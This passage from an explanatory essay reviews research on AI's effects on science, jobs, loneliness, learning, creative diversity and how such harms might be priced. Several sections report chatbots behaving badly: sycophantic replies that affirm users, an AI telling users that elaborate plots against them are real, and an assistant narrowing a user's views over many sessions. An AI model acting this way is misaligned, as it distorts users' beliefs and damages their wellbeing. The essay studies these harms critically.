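The career figures don't reliably show how AI affects a scientist's career. People who adopt new tools early may already have been more ambitious, or have had larger laboratories and more money, and would have published more anyway. The estimates also depend heavily on the data and methods. A 2024 preprint of the same study, *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus*, used 67.9 million papers and reported that AI users published 67% more papers, rather than three times as many, and became team leaders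 four years earlier. Both versions found that the range of topics narrowed.

AI could plausibly cause this narrowing because it works best in established fields with plenty of data. But scientists in those fields may also be more likely to use AI, in which case their papers would cluster together even if AI hadn't changed anyone's choice of topic. And even if AI-assisted papers cover a narrower range of topics, science as a whole could still cover a wider one if those papers add to the work that scientists would have done anyway.

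Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. AlphaFold's arrival has a clear date, and it added little for proteins whose structure was already known, which can therefore serve as the comparison group. Basic research on proteins without a known structure rose by 15–40% relative to this group. In this case, AI moved scientists towards less-studied subjects.

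That increase is relative, so it may partly reflect scientists switching from one group of proteins to the other. If each group had 100 papers a year and ten moved across, the totals would be 110 and 90, a relative increase of 22% with no additional research. The shift towards neglected proteins would still be real. Hill and Stein found no sign so far that early-stage drug development had followed. Their result on research shows that the direction of the effect depends on the tool, though it doesn't refute the broader finding of Hao and colleagues. AlphaFold supplied data where there had been none, while a tool that needs a large existing dataset favours subjects that already have one.

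### Fewer jobs for young workers

The largest dispute is about employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, a US payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, a rating of how far language models could take over their tasks.

From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Workers over 30 showed no comparable gap. Companies hired fewer young people for exposed jobs rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay changed little. Employment in the whole sample grew by 6%, so there was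 no sign of widespread job losses.

This is another difference-in-differences comparison, with exposed and less exposed occupations in place of the two towns. The parallel trends assumption is hard to meet here, because exposed occupations are mostly office jobs and office work has changed in many other ways since 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations by adjusting for them statistically. The table shows how young workers' employment changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, for companies in the data since 2018.

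| Rival cause | What the adjustment accounts for | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Higher interest rates since March 2022 | How sensitive each occupation is to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| The spread of remote work | Share of job adverts offering remote or hybrid work | −15.2 points |
| Shocks to educated workers, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic | Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points, significant only at the 10% level |
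| All three together | All of the above | −8.0 points, not significant |

A slump in the technology industry could also explain the result, as could a 2022 tax change that made software development more expensive. Removing computing jobs from the data left the result almost unchanged, and removing technology companies made it only slightly smaller.

Interest rates look like a weak explanation. The gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall. But the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

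Education is harder to rule out. Adjusting for it halves the estimate, and with all three adjustments the 95% interval runs from about −19 to +3 points, which includes both no effect and the whole unadjusted gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect, because language models are best at the written knowledge that colleges teach. The data can't show whether this is right, because exposed jobs and graduate jobs overlap so much. Graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations.

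The pandemic also distorted the starting point. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen by 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it later fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall had reversed the earlier rise by November 2022. The remaining drop of roughly 17 points came afterwards and is hard to explain as a return to normal.

The best evidence that AI contributed is that the declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to automate tasks rather than to get help with them. This link was steadily weaker for older workers. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still call their results descriptive rather than causal, which seems right.

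Even if AI caused the whole gap, that would not mean it eliminated 19% of young people's jobs. Some of those who failed to find exposed jobs probably took less exposed ones, which would lower employment in the first group of occupations and raise it in the second. Exposed occupations employed 57% of these young workers at the start. Employment then fell 11% in those occupations and rose 10% in the others, so total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%.

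The sample may also exaggerate the gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 points (with a 95% interval that includes zero) in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference. Another possible reason is that young people have moved to companies outside the ADP sample, which has few very small firms.

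### Studies that find little effect

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses a monthly government survey to compare unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 with unemployment among older graduates and young people without degrees. It focuses on the summer of 2026, which Fairlie and Wu thought might be the first when AI use was widespread enough to affect new graduates. Unemployment among the younger graduates had not risen significantly relative to either group or to previous summers. The official rate excludes the many graduates who want a job but are not actively looking. Including them added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion.

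This conflicts with the payroll study less than it seems to. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but works in a café counts as employed, so Fairlie and Wu's measure would miss the change. They also compared 2026 with the four previous years. If AI had been reducing hiring since 2023, those years would already include part of the effect, and the comparison would understate it. Their results are still evidence against the sudden surge in graduate unemployment that several business leaders had predicted.

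Looking at the whole labour market, the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of occupations was broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to Brookings. The Lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a study of all workers could easily miss even a considerable effect on them.

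The newest national figures can support either side. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report that the Burning Glass Institute produced with RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, helped to found. The report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005 to 2019 growth trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

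That estimate assumes the old trend would otherwise have continued unchanged, so the shortfall includes the effects of everything that has changed since 2019. The report mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. If companies hired several years' worth of office staff in 2021, they would have needed to hire fewer in 2024 even without ChatGPT.

*BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) reports that unemployment fell to 4.03% in November 2026, its lowest since January 2025, although payroll jobs shrank by 6,000. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" market that Goldman Sachs expects to last another year. A general hiring slowdown hurts people looking for their first job most, with or without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a similar gap appears in jobs that don't require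 a degree and among 18–21-year-olds, where exposed and unexposed occupations depend more equally on new entrants.

Given these studies, large job losses across the US economy up to late 2026 are unlikely. The studies don't rule out a sizeable effect on young people's chances of entering certain office jobs. Neither low unemployment nor the 1.5 million missing jobs is evidence of whether that effect exists.

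### Call centres

Call centres seem like an easier case, because chatbots can do much of the same work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, reports that worldwide employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount fell year on year in each of the latest eight quarters, but in none of the previous 62, which go back to 2009.

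Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, also compared call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. The two followed similar trends before ChatGPT's release, but afterwards call centres stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing. The similar earlier trends make this comparison better evidence than the global total, and the continued growth in other office work counts against a general slump as the cause. The comparison can't rule out a cause that affected only call centres, such as customers moving from phone calls to websites and apps.

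Yet in the Philippines, one of the industry's main hubs, companies were still hiring. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a column by the economist JC Punongbayan, reports that contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million. These figures come from an industry association and cover more than call centres, so the two sources don't measure quite the same thing.

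Call-centre jobs could be falling worldwide while rising in the Philippines, and AI could have contributed to both changes. Fortune (2026) cites research showing that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%, and quotes the economist Emma Harrington, who suggests that AI may now make labour easier to trade across languages in the same way. A company might then close a call centre in a rich country, give some of its work to a chatbot and send the rest to Manila. A study that used the Philippines as the unexposed comparison group would overstate the job losses from AI, because AI would have raised employment in the Philippines.

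Growth also doesn't show that AI has done the Philippines no harm, since hiring might have been faster without it. The industry has cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million, but Punongbayan thinks this is partly because the original target was too ambitious. American politicians are also considering measures to discourage companies from sending call-centre work abroad, and clients may be delaying expansion until they know the outcome. If Philippine hiring slowed in 2027, an evaluator would have to separate the effect of that delay from the effect of automation, perhaps by comparing centres that serve American customers with those that serve other countries.

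## What have studies of chatbots and AI assistants found?

Companies usually test a chatbot by checking its answers one at a time. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that such tests can't show that months of use are safe, because some harms depend on the whole history of a person's exchanges with the system. They call the tendency to underestimate these harms "trajectory neglect". Their example is a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who read the replies separately would approve them all. Over many sessions, however, the assistant may learn which explanations the user accepts and keep repeating them, until the user finds it hard to consider any other.

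Li and colleagues give three reasons why people overlook slow harm. Anyone can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a gradual change in a user's judgement leaves no such record. The cause is also hard to establish. If someone becomes isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, the person may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both. Finally, researchers have a clear target when they test answers, but to study users they have to choose an outcome, a starting point and a duration, and different users may change in different ways.

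They also caution that repetition alone is not harm. People learn through repetition, good advice changes minds, and regular conversation may help someone who is lonely. Anyone claiming harm must therefore name a bad outcome and show that AI use contributes to it. Li and colleagues present no new data, but they hypothesize that chatbots could tailor their influence more closely than feeds do, since a chatbot can write a reply to fit the user's latest objection and may remember that objection next time. Other researchers have begun to measure particular outcomes.

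### Loneliness and dependence

In *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, Gault (2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness led people to use AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained the link.

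Lonely people could be more common among users of AI companions even if the companions had no effect on loneliness or reduced it. Suppose 30% of young people are lonely and AI has no effect on anyone's loneliness. If half of the lonely ones use an AI companion and a quarter of the others do, about a third of all young people use one, as in the survey. About 46% of users are then lonely, compared with 22% of non-users. If the companions had instead ended the loneliness of one in five lonely users, 37% of users would still be lonely, which is well above the rate for non-users.

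Following the same people over time can show whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that their answer to whether talking to a chatbot makes people less lonely was a clear no. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) similarly found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. But the order of events doesn't establish the cause. Someone whose relationship is failing might start confiding in a chatbot in March and be much lonelier by July because of the break-up. The Star notes that Folk and Dunn tracked major life events, which helps account for cases like this, but may miss gradual changes such as a fading friendship.

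Randomised experiments avoid this problem. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people, run jointly by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to one of three kinds of conversation. According to Li and colleagues, the updated version of the paper reports no significant effects of these conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers did not randomise the amount of use, so this result is as ambiguous as Gallup's.

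The null result is also weak evidence that chatbots are harmless. The trial compared kinds of chatbot use and had no group without a chatbot. It had about 327 people in each of the three modes, so by the rule of thumb for sample size, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more, or somewhat smaller ones after adjusting for people's starting scores.

In trials that do compare a chatbot with something else, the result depends on the alternative. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews several:

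- An AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger.
- Daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. However, the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions.
- Students who had a wellness companion for six weeks improved in mood and general well-being compared with students who did not get the app.

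Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, compared using a companion chatbot with playing word games over three weeks and found no significant overall effect on people's social lives. A trial this short cannot rule out the possibility that a chatbot comforts a lonely person in the evening but harms them over a year by gradually taking the place of friends.

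### Two weeks without AI

Most people don't use general-purpose assistants for company. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. In a mid-2026 experiment, they tested whether ordinary, practical use still affects people's social lives. They paid 625 ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants, about half for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites.

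Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, with a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.19, calculated from the reported significance level. The two-week group also had 0.18 standard deviations more in-person contact. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of consulting a chatbot. The group's working time, mood and broader well-being did not change significantly. Zhao and colleagues point out that earlier studies of similar length also found little change in well-being, including *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), which used 20 daily sessions to test chatbots tuned to seek or avoid a relationship with the user.

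Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, which is larger than before but well within the margin of error. The two-week group said they were still using AI less, but among those who shared their ChatGPT records, the reduction was not significantly different from the control group's. The effect may have lasted because people kept up their new social habits, or the follow-up estimate may be too high by chance.

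Dropout is the main weakness. About 26% of the one-day group did not complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, who could earn an $80 bonus. If the one-day participants who dropped out were less lonely than those who stayed, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of giving up AI. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after reweighting the data for dropout, but reweighting corrects only for characteristics they had measured. Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who believe that AI isolates its users may report feeling less lonely without it.

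People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer showed larger reductions in loneliness, while the amount of daily use made no difference. A cumulative effect would produce this pattern if years of use had slowly changed whom people turn to for help. But early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways, and the researchers could not randomise when people opened their accounts.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

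How a chatbot responds may matter as much as how often people use it. A sycophantic chatbot affirms whatever the user thinks. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some discussed personal problems every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a control group had no chatbot.

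At the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They did not spend less time with other people. They became relatively more inclined to seek advice from the AI, although they still slightly preferred friends and family.

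Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. People felt more understood by other humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points with the neutral chatbot but only 0.13 points with the sycophantic one. The smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the fall in satisfaction. This explanation has weaker support than the fall itself, because the researchers randomised the chatbot's style but not how understood people felt. The effect could be larger outside the trial, because many chatbots remember past conversations and the ones in the trial did not.

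In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic chatbot. A developer that chose a style based on users' choices would therefore tend to pick the one that lowered satisfaction with human company.

### Skills that people stop practising

A chatbot can improve people's work while they have it but leave them less able to do the work alone. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. They randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with their usual books and notes, with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a tutoring version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of the answer. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

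| Practice method | Practice score compared with books and notes | Exam score compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring chatbot | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The pupils who had used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less. An evaluation based on their practice scores or their opinions would have shown a benefit. The tutoring version avoided the harm, so the loss came from how the pupils used AI, not simply from having access to it.

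The exam came straight after the practice session, so it measured how much pupils learned that day but not whether they lost existing skills or caught up before the end of the year. The plain chatbot was also wrong about half the time, whereas current models seldom make mistakes in school mathematics. Correct worked solutions might teach pupils more, but they would also make copying more rewarding, so a better model could improve or worsen learning.

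*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń and colleagues, examined skills that doctors already had. It used records from four centres in Poland that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the software, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

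The doctors may have searched less carefully without the software because they had come to rely on it to direct their attention. But the study only compared results before and after the software was introduced, with no group of doctors who never had it. The doctors may also have been busier, since the number of examinations rose from 795 before to 1,382 after (648 without the software and 734 with it), and the patients may have been different.

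Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the original 28.4%, although such software generally raises detection in randomised trials. Busier doctors or healthier patients may have lowered the rate in examinations both with and without the software. Or the doctors' own skill may have fallen so much that the software made up for only about half of the loss. A better test would randomly assign some centres to keep working without AI, then compare doctors from all the centres in examinations without it.

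### Texts that become more alike

When AI makes writing more uniform, each text may still be good, so the loss appears only when someone compares many texts. Doshi and Hauser measured this in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). About 300 people wrote very short stories. Some had no help, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Readers rated stories from the last group about 8% more novel than the unaided ones, and less creative writers gained the most. But the AI-assisted stories were roughly 10% more similar to one another.

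Each writer therefore had a reason to use AI, although the collection as a whole became less varied. The hiring model of algorithmic monoculture has the same conflict between individual and collective results. The randomised writing experiment covered one sitting and used ideas from one model, so it can't show whether published fiction is becoming more uniform.

Ashkinaze and colleagues got a different result in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2025), a brainstorming experiment in which people saw earlier participants' ideas, sometimes mixed with ideas from ChatGPT, before adding their own. A high share of AI ideas made the group's ideas more diverse but did not make individual ideas more creative. This may be because participants already had other people's ideas to imitate, so the AI gave them something new. Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers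 each started from nothing, which may have kept their stories varied.

If many people use AI for ideas, it also matters whether different companies' models give similar answers, because switching models might then not add much variety. Jiang and colleagues' *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that models do give similar answers. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and nearly all of them seemed to fall into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

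Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, rechecked this claim and found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. In their own sample of 750 replies from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river. Replies about time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics they tried. These findings correct the earlier description, but they hardly show that the models' replies are varied.

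Schaeffer and colleagues' more important criticism is that Jiang and colleagues used too low a baseline. Jiang and colleagues scored how close pairs of replies were in meaning, where a score near 1 means almost the same, and treated scores above 0.8 as convergence. They compared replies to the same prompt with replies to unrelated prompts, which typically scored about 0.11. Any two metaphors about time will score higher than that because they share a subject and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used a baseline of replies that answered the same prompt with different ideas, and 20–32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains after this correction.

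Neither team collected answers from people. If 750 people wrote a metaphor about time, many might choose a river too. Without that comparison, the results can't show how much variety is lost when people ask a model instead of thinking of their own ideas. Doshi and Hauser's experiment is better evidence on this point because it included a group of unaided writers. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that different prompts reliably produced more varied replies, so companies or users could reduce the similarity without retraining the models.

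### What companies can learn from real conversations

Experiments usually involve a few hundred or a few thousand people, who know that researchers are studying them. AI companies hold records of millions of ordinary conversations, which can reveal rare problems that are unlikely to appear in an experiment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched such records for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to make judgements or take actions that don't reflect their own values. They call this "disempowerment". They studied Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work.

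The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, using a method that kept them from reading the conversations. A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest on a scale from "none" to "severe" and summarised what happened. Software then grouped similar summaries, and a model described each group without identifying anyone. In one group, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest and seemed to send the AI's messages word for word. In another, the AI told users they were right to believe in elaborate plots against them.

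Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues use 100 million conversations a day as an illustration, of which about 76,000 would have this potential. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of conversations about software development.

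These are mostly measures of risk, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that the user had acted in a way that didn't reflect their values in 0.018%. Some users, for example, came back to say they regretted sending a message the AI had written. The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, because most people who regret something don't return to say so.

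The rating model could also have labelled some conversations as severe when they were not. Its ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95% of the time, but a moderate case labelled as severe could still fall within that margin. Because severe cases are so rare, even occasional errors matter. If the model wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

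The method's biggest limitation for measuring cumulative effects is that it treats every conversation separately. Suppose each user has 300 conversations a year. If severe cases fell at random, about one user in five would have at least one a year. If they were concentrated among people who had 50 each, only about one user in 220 would be affected, but far more seriously. The measured rate would be the same in both cases, so a company would have to link each person's conversations over time to tell them apart, which would give up some of the privacy that the method protects.

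Among the conversations in these records that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The cause is unclear. The models changed, but the kinds of people who leave ratings and how much they trust AI may have changed too. Users also rated conversations with this potential positively more often than average, which is consistent with the preference for sycophantic chatbots in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. Good ratings are therefore poor evidence that a chatbot is not causing this kind of harm.

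Anthropic published the instructions it gave the rating model, so another company could repeat the analysis on its own chatbot. Outside researchers can't check the original results, because Anthropic holds the conversations. Even with full access, they would see only what people typed, so they wouldn't know that a user had stopped calling a friend unless the user mentioned it.

### Causes, duration and effects on other people

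The strongest causal evidence comes from short studies of the people who used the AI. The longer studies are observational.

| Finding | Did chance decide who was exposed? | How long the study followed the outcome | Whose outcome it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up AI reduces loneliness | Yes, but with uneven dropout | About a month | Users |
| Sycophantic chatbots lower satisfaction with human contact | Yes | Three weeks | Users |
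| Practising with a plain chatbot lowers exam scores | Yes | The same session | Users |
| AI ideas make stories more alike | Yes | One sitting | The set of stories |
| Doctors find fewer growths without AI after getting used to it | No | Three months | Patients |
| AI companionship predicts loneliness or lower well-being | No | Up to a year | Users |

None of the randomised studies followed people for more than a few weeks after they started or stopped using AI. Only the loneliness result was checked again after the treatment ended, and many participants had dropped out by then.

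The colonoscopy study comes closest to measuring harm to people who don't use the system, because a doctor who had lost skill could miss a growth in any patient. The similarity of stories also affects readers, although Doshi and Hauser did not test whether readers noticed or minded.

The deactivation experiment probably also affected people outside it. When participants asked a colleague for help instead of a chatbot, the colleague gained some company and lost some working time. Zhao and colleagues surveyed only the participants, so their estimate leaves out both effects. In an office where everyone else has switched to chatbots, a worker who has never used one will get fewer questions, and may be lonelier or get more done. Measuring these effects would require randomising whole offices and surveying everyone in them, including the people who don't use AI.

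## Can the damage be given a price?

Arthur Pigou's remedy for an externality was a tax equal to the harm that one more unit of the activity does to other people. Suppose a driver's shortcut through a side street costs the residents $1 in noise, fumes and delay. With a $1 charge, a driver who would save 50 cents' worth of time stays on the motorway, while one who is late for a $200 appointment still takes the shortcut. A Pigouvian tax discourages only the trips that are worth less to the driver than they cost the residents, so it isn't meant to end the harm entirely.

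Ronald Coase objected in 1960 that such a tax may be unnecessary. If the law is clear about who has the right to a quiet street, and bargaining is easy, the residents and the driver can reach a deal themselves. But as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) point out in *The AI Layoff Trap*, Coase accepted that bargaining fails among large numbers of people. With 14,000 vehicles a day on Fort Lee Road, no household could negotiate with every driver. Bargaining is even harder over effects that people don't know about.

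A tax avoids the bargaining, but somebody has to set the rate.

### How long the harm lasts

A single use of a system may do harm for years. Let m be the damage to other people in the first year, in money, and let d be the share that fades each year, as in the stock model. The damage is then m in the first year, m(1 − d) in the second and m(1 − d)² in the third. Economists also give less weight to damage that comes later. At a discount rate of r, damage a year from now counts 1/(1 + r) times as much as damage today. The right charge is the sum of the whole series:

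charge = m + m(1 − d)/(1 + r) + m(1 − d)²/(1 + r)² + … = m(1 + r)/(r + d)

If one use does 1 cent of damage in its first year, the charge in cents is as follows.

| Share of the harm that fades each year | r = 1% | r = 3% | r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 16.8 | 12.9 | 10.5 |
| None | 101 | 34.3 | 21 |

At a discount rate of 3%, the charge is about 2 cents if half the harm fades each year and about 13 cents if only 5% does. Uncertainty about d alone therefore leaves the price uncertain by a factor of more than six, and even a perfect one-year study would not narrow this range. The discount rate matters a great deal for a harm that lasts and hardly at all for one that fades quickly.

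Feedback makes the price even less certain. If feedback in the earlier example cuts the net fading from 5% to 1% a year, the charge at a 3% discount rate doubles to about 26 cents. If the harm generates new harm worth 8% or more of its size each year, the discounted harms at that rate have no finite total. Real harms can't grow forever, so the price would depend on when the growth stopped.

The first-year damage is also hard to measure, because ordinary experiments estimate the wrong part of it. In the writing-tool example, using the tool lowered a person's own trust by 0.2 points, and full adoption by everyone else lowered it by another 12. In a town of 10,001 people, one new user therefore lowers each other person's trust by 0.0012 points, or 12 points in total. A Pigouvian tax should charge for those 12 points. An ordinary experiment instead measures the 0.2 points that the user loses,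 which the user can take into account if the loss is noticeable.

Even a correct estimate of the damage in points of trust doesn't give it a price, because trust isn't bought and sold. Economists usually deal with this by asking people how much they would pay to avoid a loss or accept as compensation for it.

### What students would pay for everyone to leave

The standard way to value a free product is to find out how much people would have to be paid to give it up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked roughly 1,900 American users whether they would give up chatbots for a month in return for a sum chosen at random between $1 and $500. The answers implied an average value of $124.50 per user, though half of users would have accepted about $11. Multiplied by 115 million users and 12 months, the average gives a benefit of $172 billion a year.

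This method compares having the product with going without it while everyone else keeps it. If other people's use makes life worse for people who don't use it, the estimate includes the harm of being left out and overstates how much people benefit from the product existing.

In summer 2023, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured the difference with more than 1,000 US college students (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024). They asked TikTok and Instagram users to put a price on four weeks without the platform in three situations. A computer drew the payment at random, and students could receive it only if they had said they would accept less, so exaggerating could not raise the payment.

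| Who leaves for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Asks for $55 | Asks for $47 |
| The student, after all other participants at the university have been offered money to leave | Asks for $39 | Asks for $37 |
| All participants at the university, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

By the standard measure, TikTok is worth $55 to the average student who uses it, but that student would also pay $24 to have it gone from campus. Compared with a campus without TikTok, these figures imply that being off it while others use it is $79 worse, while staying on it is only $24 worse, so the student stays. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) calls this a product market trap and reports that fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying on a platform they wished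 did not exist.

Nobody seems to have run this experiment on chatbots, but job applicants might feel obliged to use one because their rivals do. Suppose, hypothetically, that being without a chatbot while others have one is $50 a month worse than living in a world without chatbots. The average user's monthly benefit would then be $74.50, and each of the roughly 91 million Americans aged 18 to 64 who don't use chatbots would lose $50 a month. The total annual benefit would fall from $172 billion to about $49 billion. The standard survey would produce the same result whether the true figure was $50 or zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out externalities, good or bad.

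Participants in the student experiment may have doubted that everyone would really leave. The mass deactivation would go ahead only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up, and Instagram participants put the chance of that at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform's existence, so this doubt probably made the estimated harm too small. The students might also have been expressing a general dislike of technology companies. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with navigation apps and found that students clearly wanted to keep them.

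Selection is a more serious problem. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused may value the platforms more. The results also depend on how the researchers asked. Although 60% of TikTok users would pay for everyone to leave, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. For Instagram, 46% would pay for everyone to leave, while 57% would prefer a world without it. The Instagram result is also fragile because the average is only $6. Some of the researchers founded Nomo, a company that promotes group breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

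The main limitation for slow effects is that people can put a price only on harm they notice. The Turkish pupils who learned less with a plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, so they would not have paid to avoid the loss. The navigation result has a similar gap because the students valued the apps as users, and the survey did not ask residents of streets like Fort Lee Road.

The result also does not translate directly into a tax. Each new user makes a platform more useful to other users and makes life worse for non-users, so a tax that reduces use would hurt users and help non-users. Bursztyn and colleagues calculate that a tax high enough to make everyone leave the platforms would have left the students in their sample better off. A smaller tax might do so too, as they suggest, but they did not measure how students would feel if, say, half of their classmates left. They see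 a clearer case for regulating features that make it harder to stay away, such as TikTok's hiding of comments from people without an account.

### Harms with a meter

The best-known price for a lasting harm is the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does over its lifetime in the atmosphere. Economists disagree about the discount rate and how much future damage to expect, as they would for AI, but they agree on what to count. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whether it comes from a car in Rome or a power station in Ohio, and officials can calculate emissions from the fuel burned. A government can therefore charge every emitter the same rate without working out whose emissions caused which flood.

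AI's social effects have no standard unit like the tonne used for carbon emissions. The same thousand words from a chatbot may teach one reader algebra and encourage another's delusion. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) compares eight kinds of possible harm and finds measurement problems with all of them, though some are much easier to count than others.

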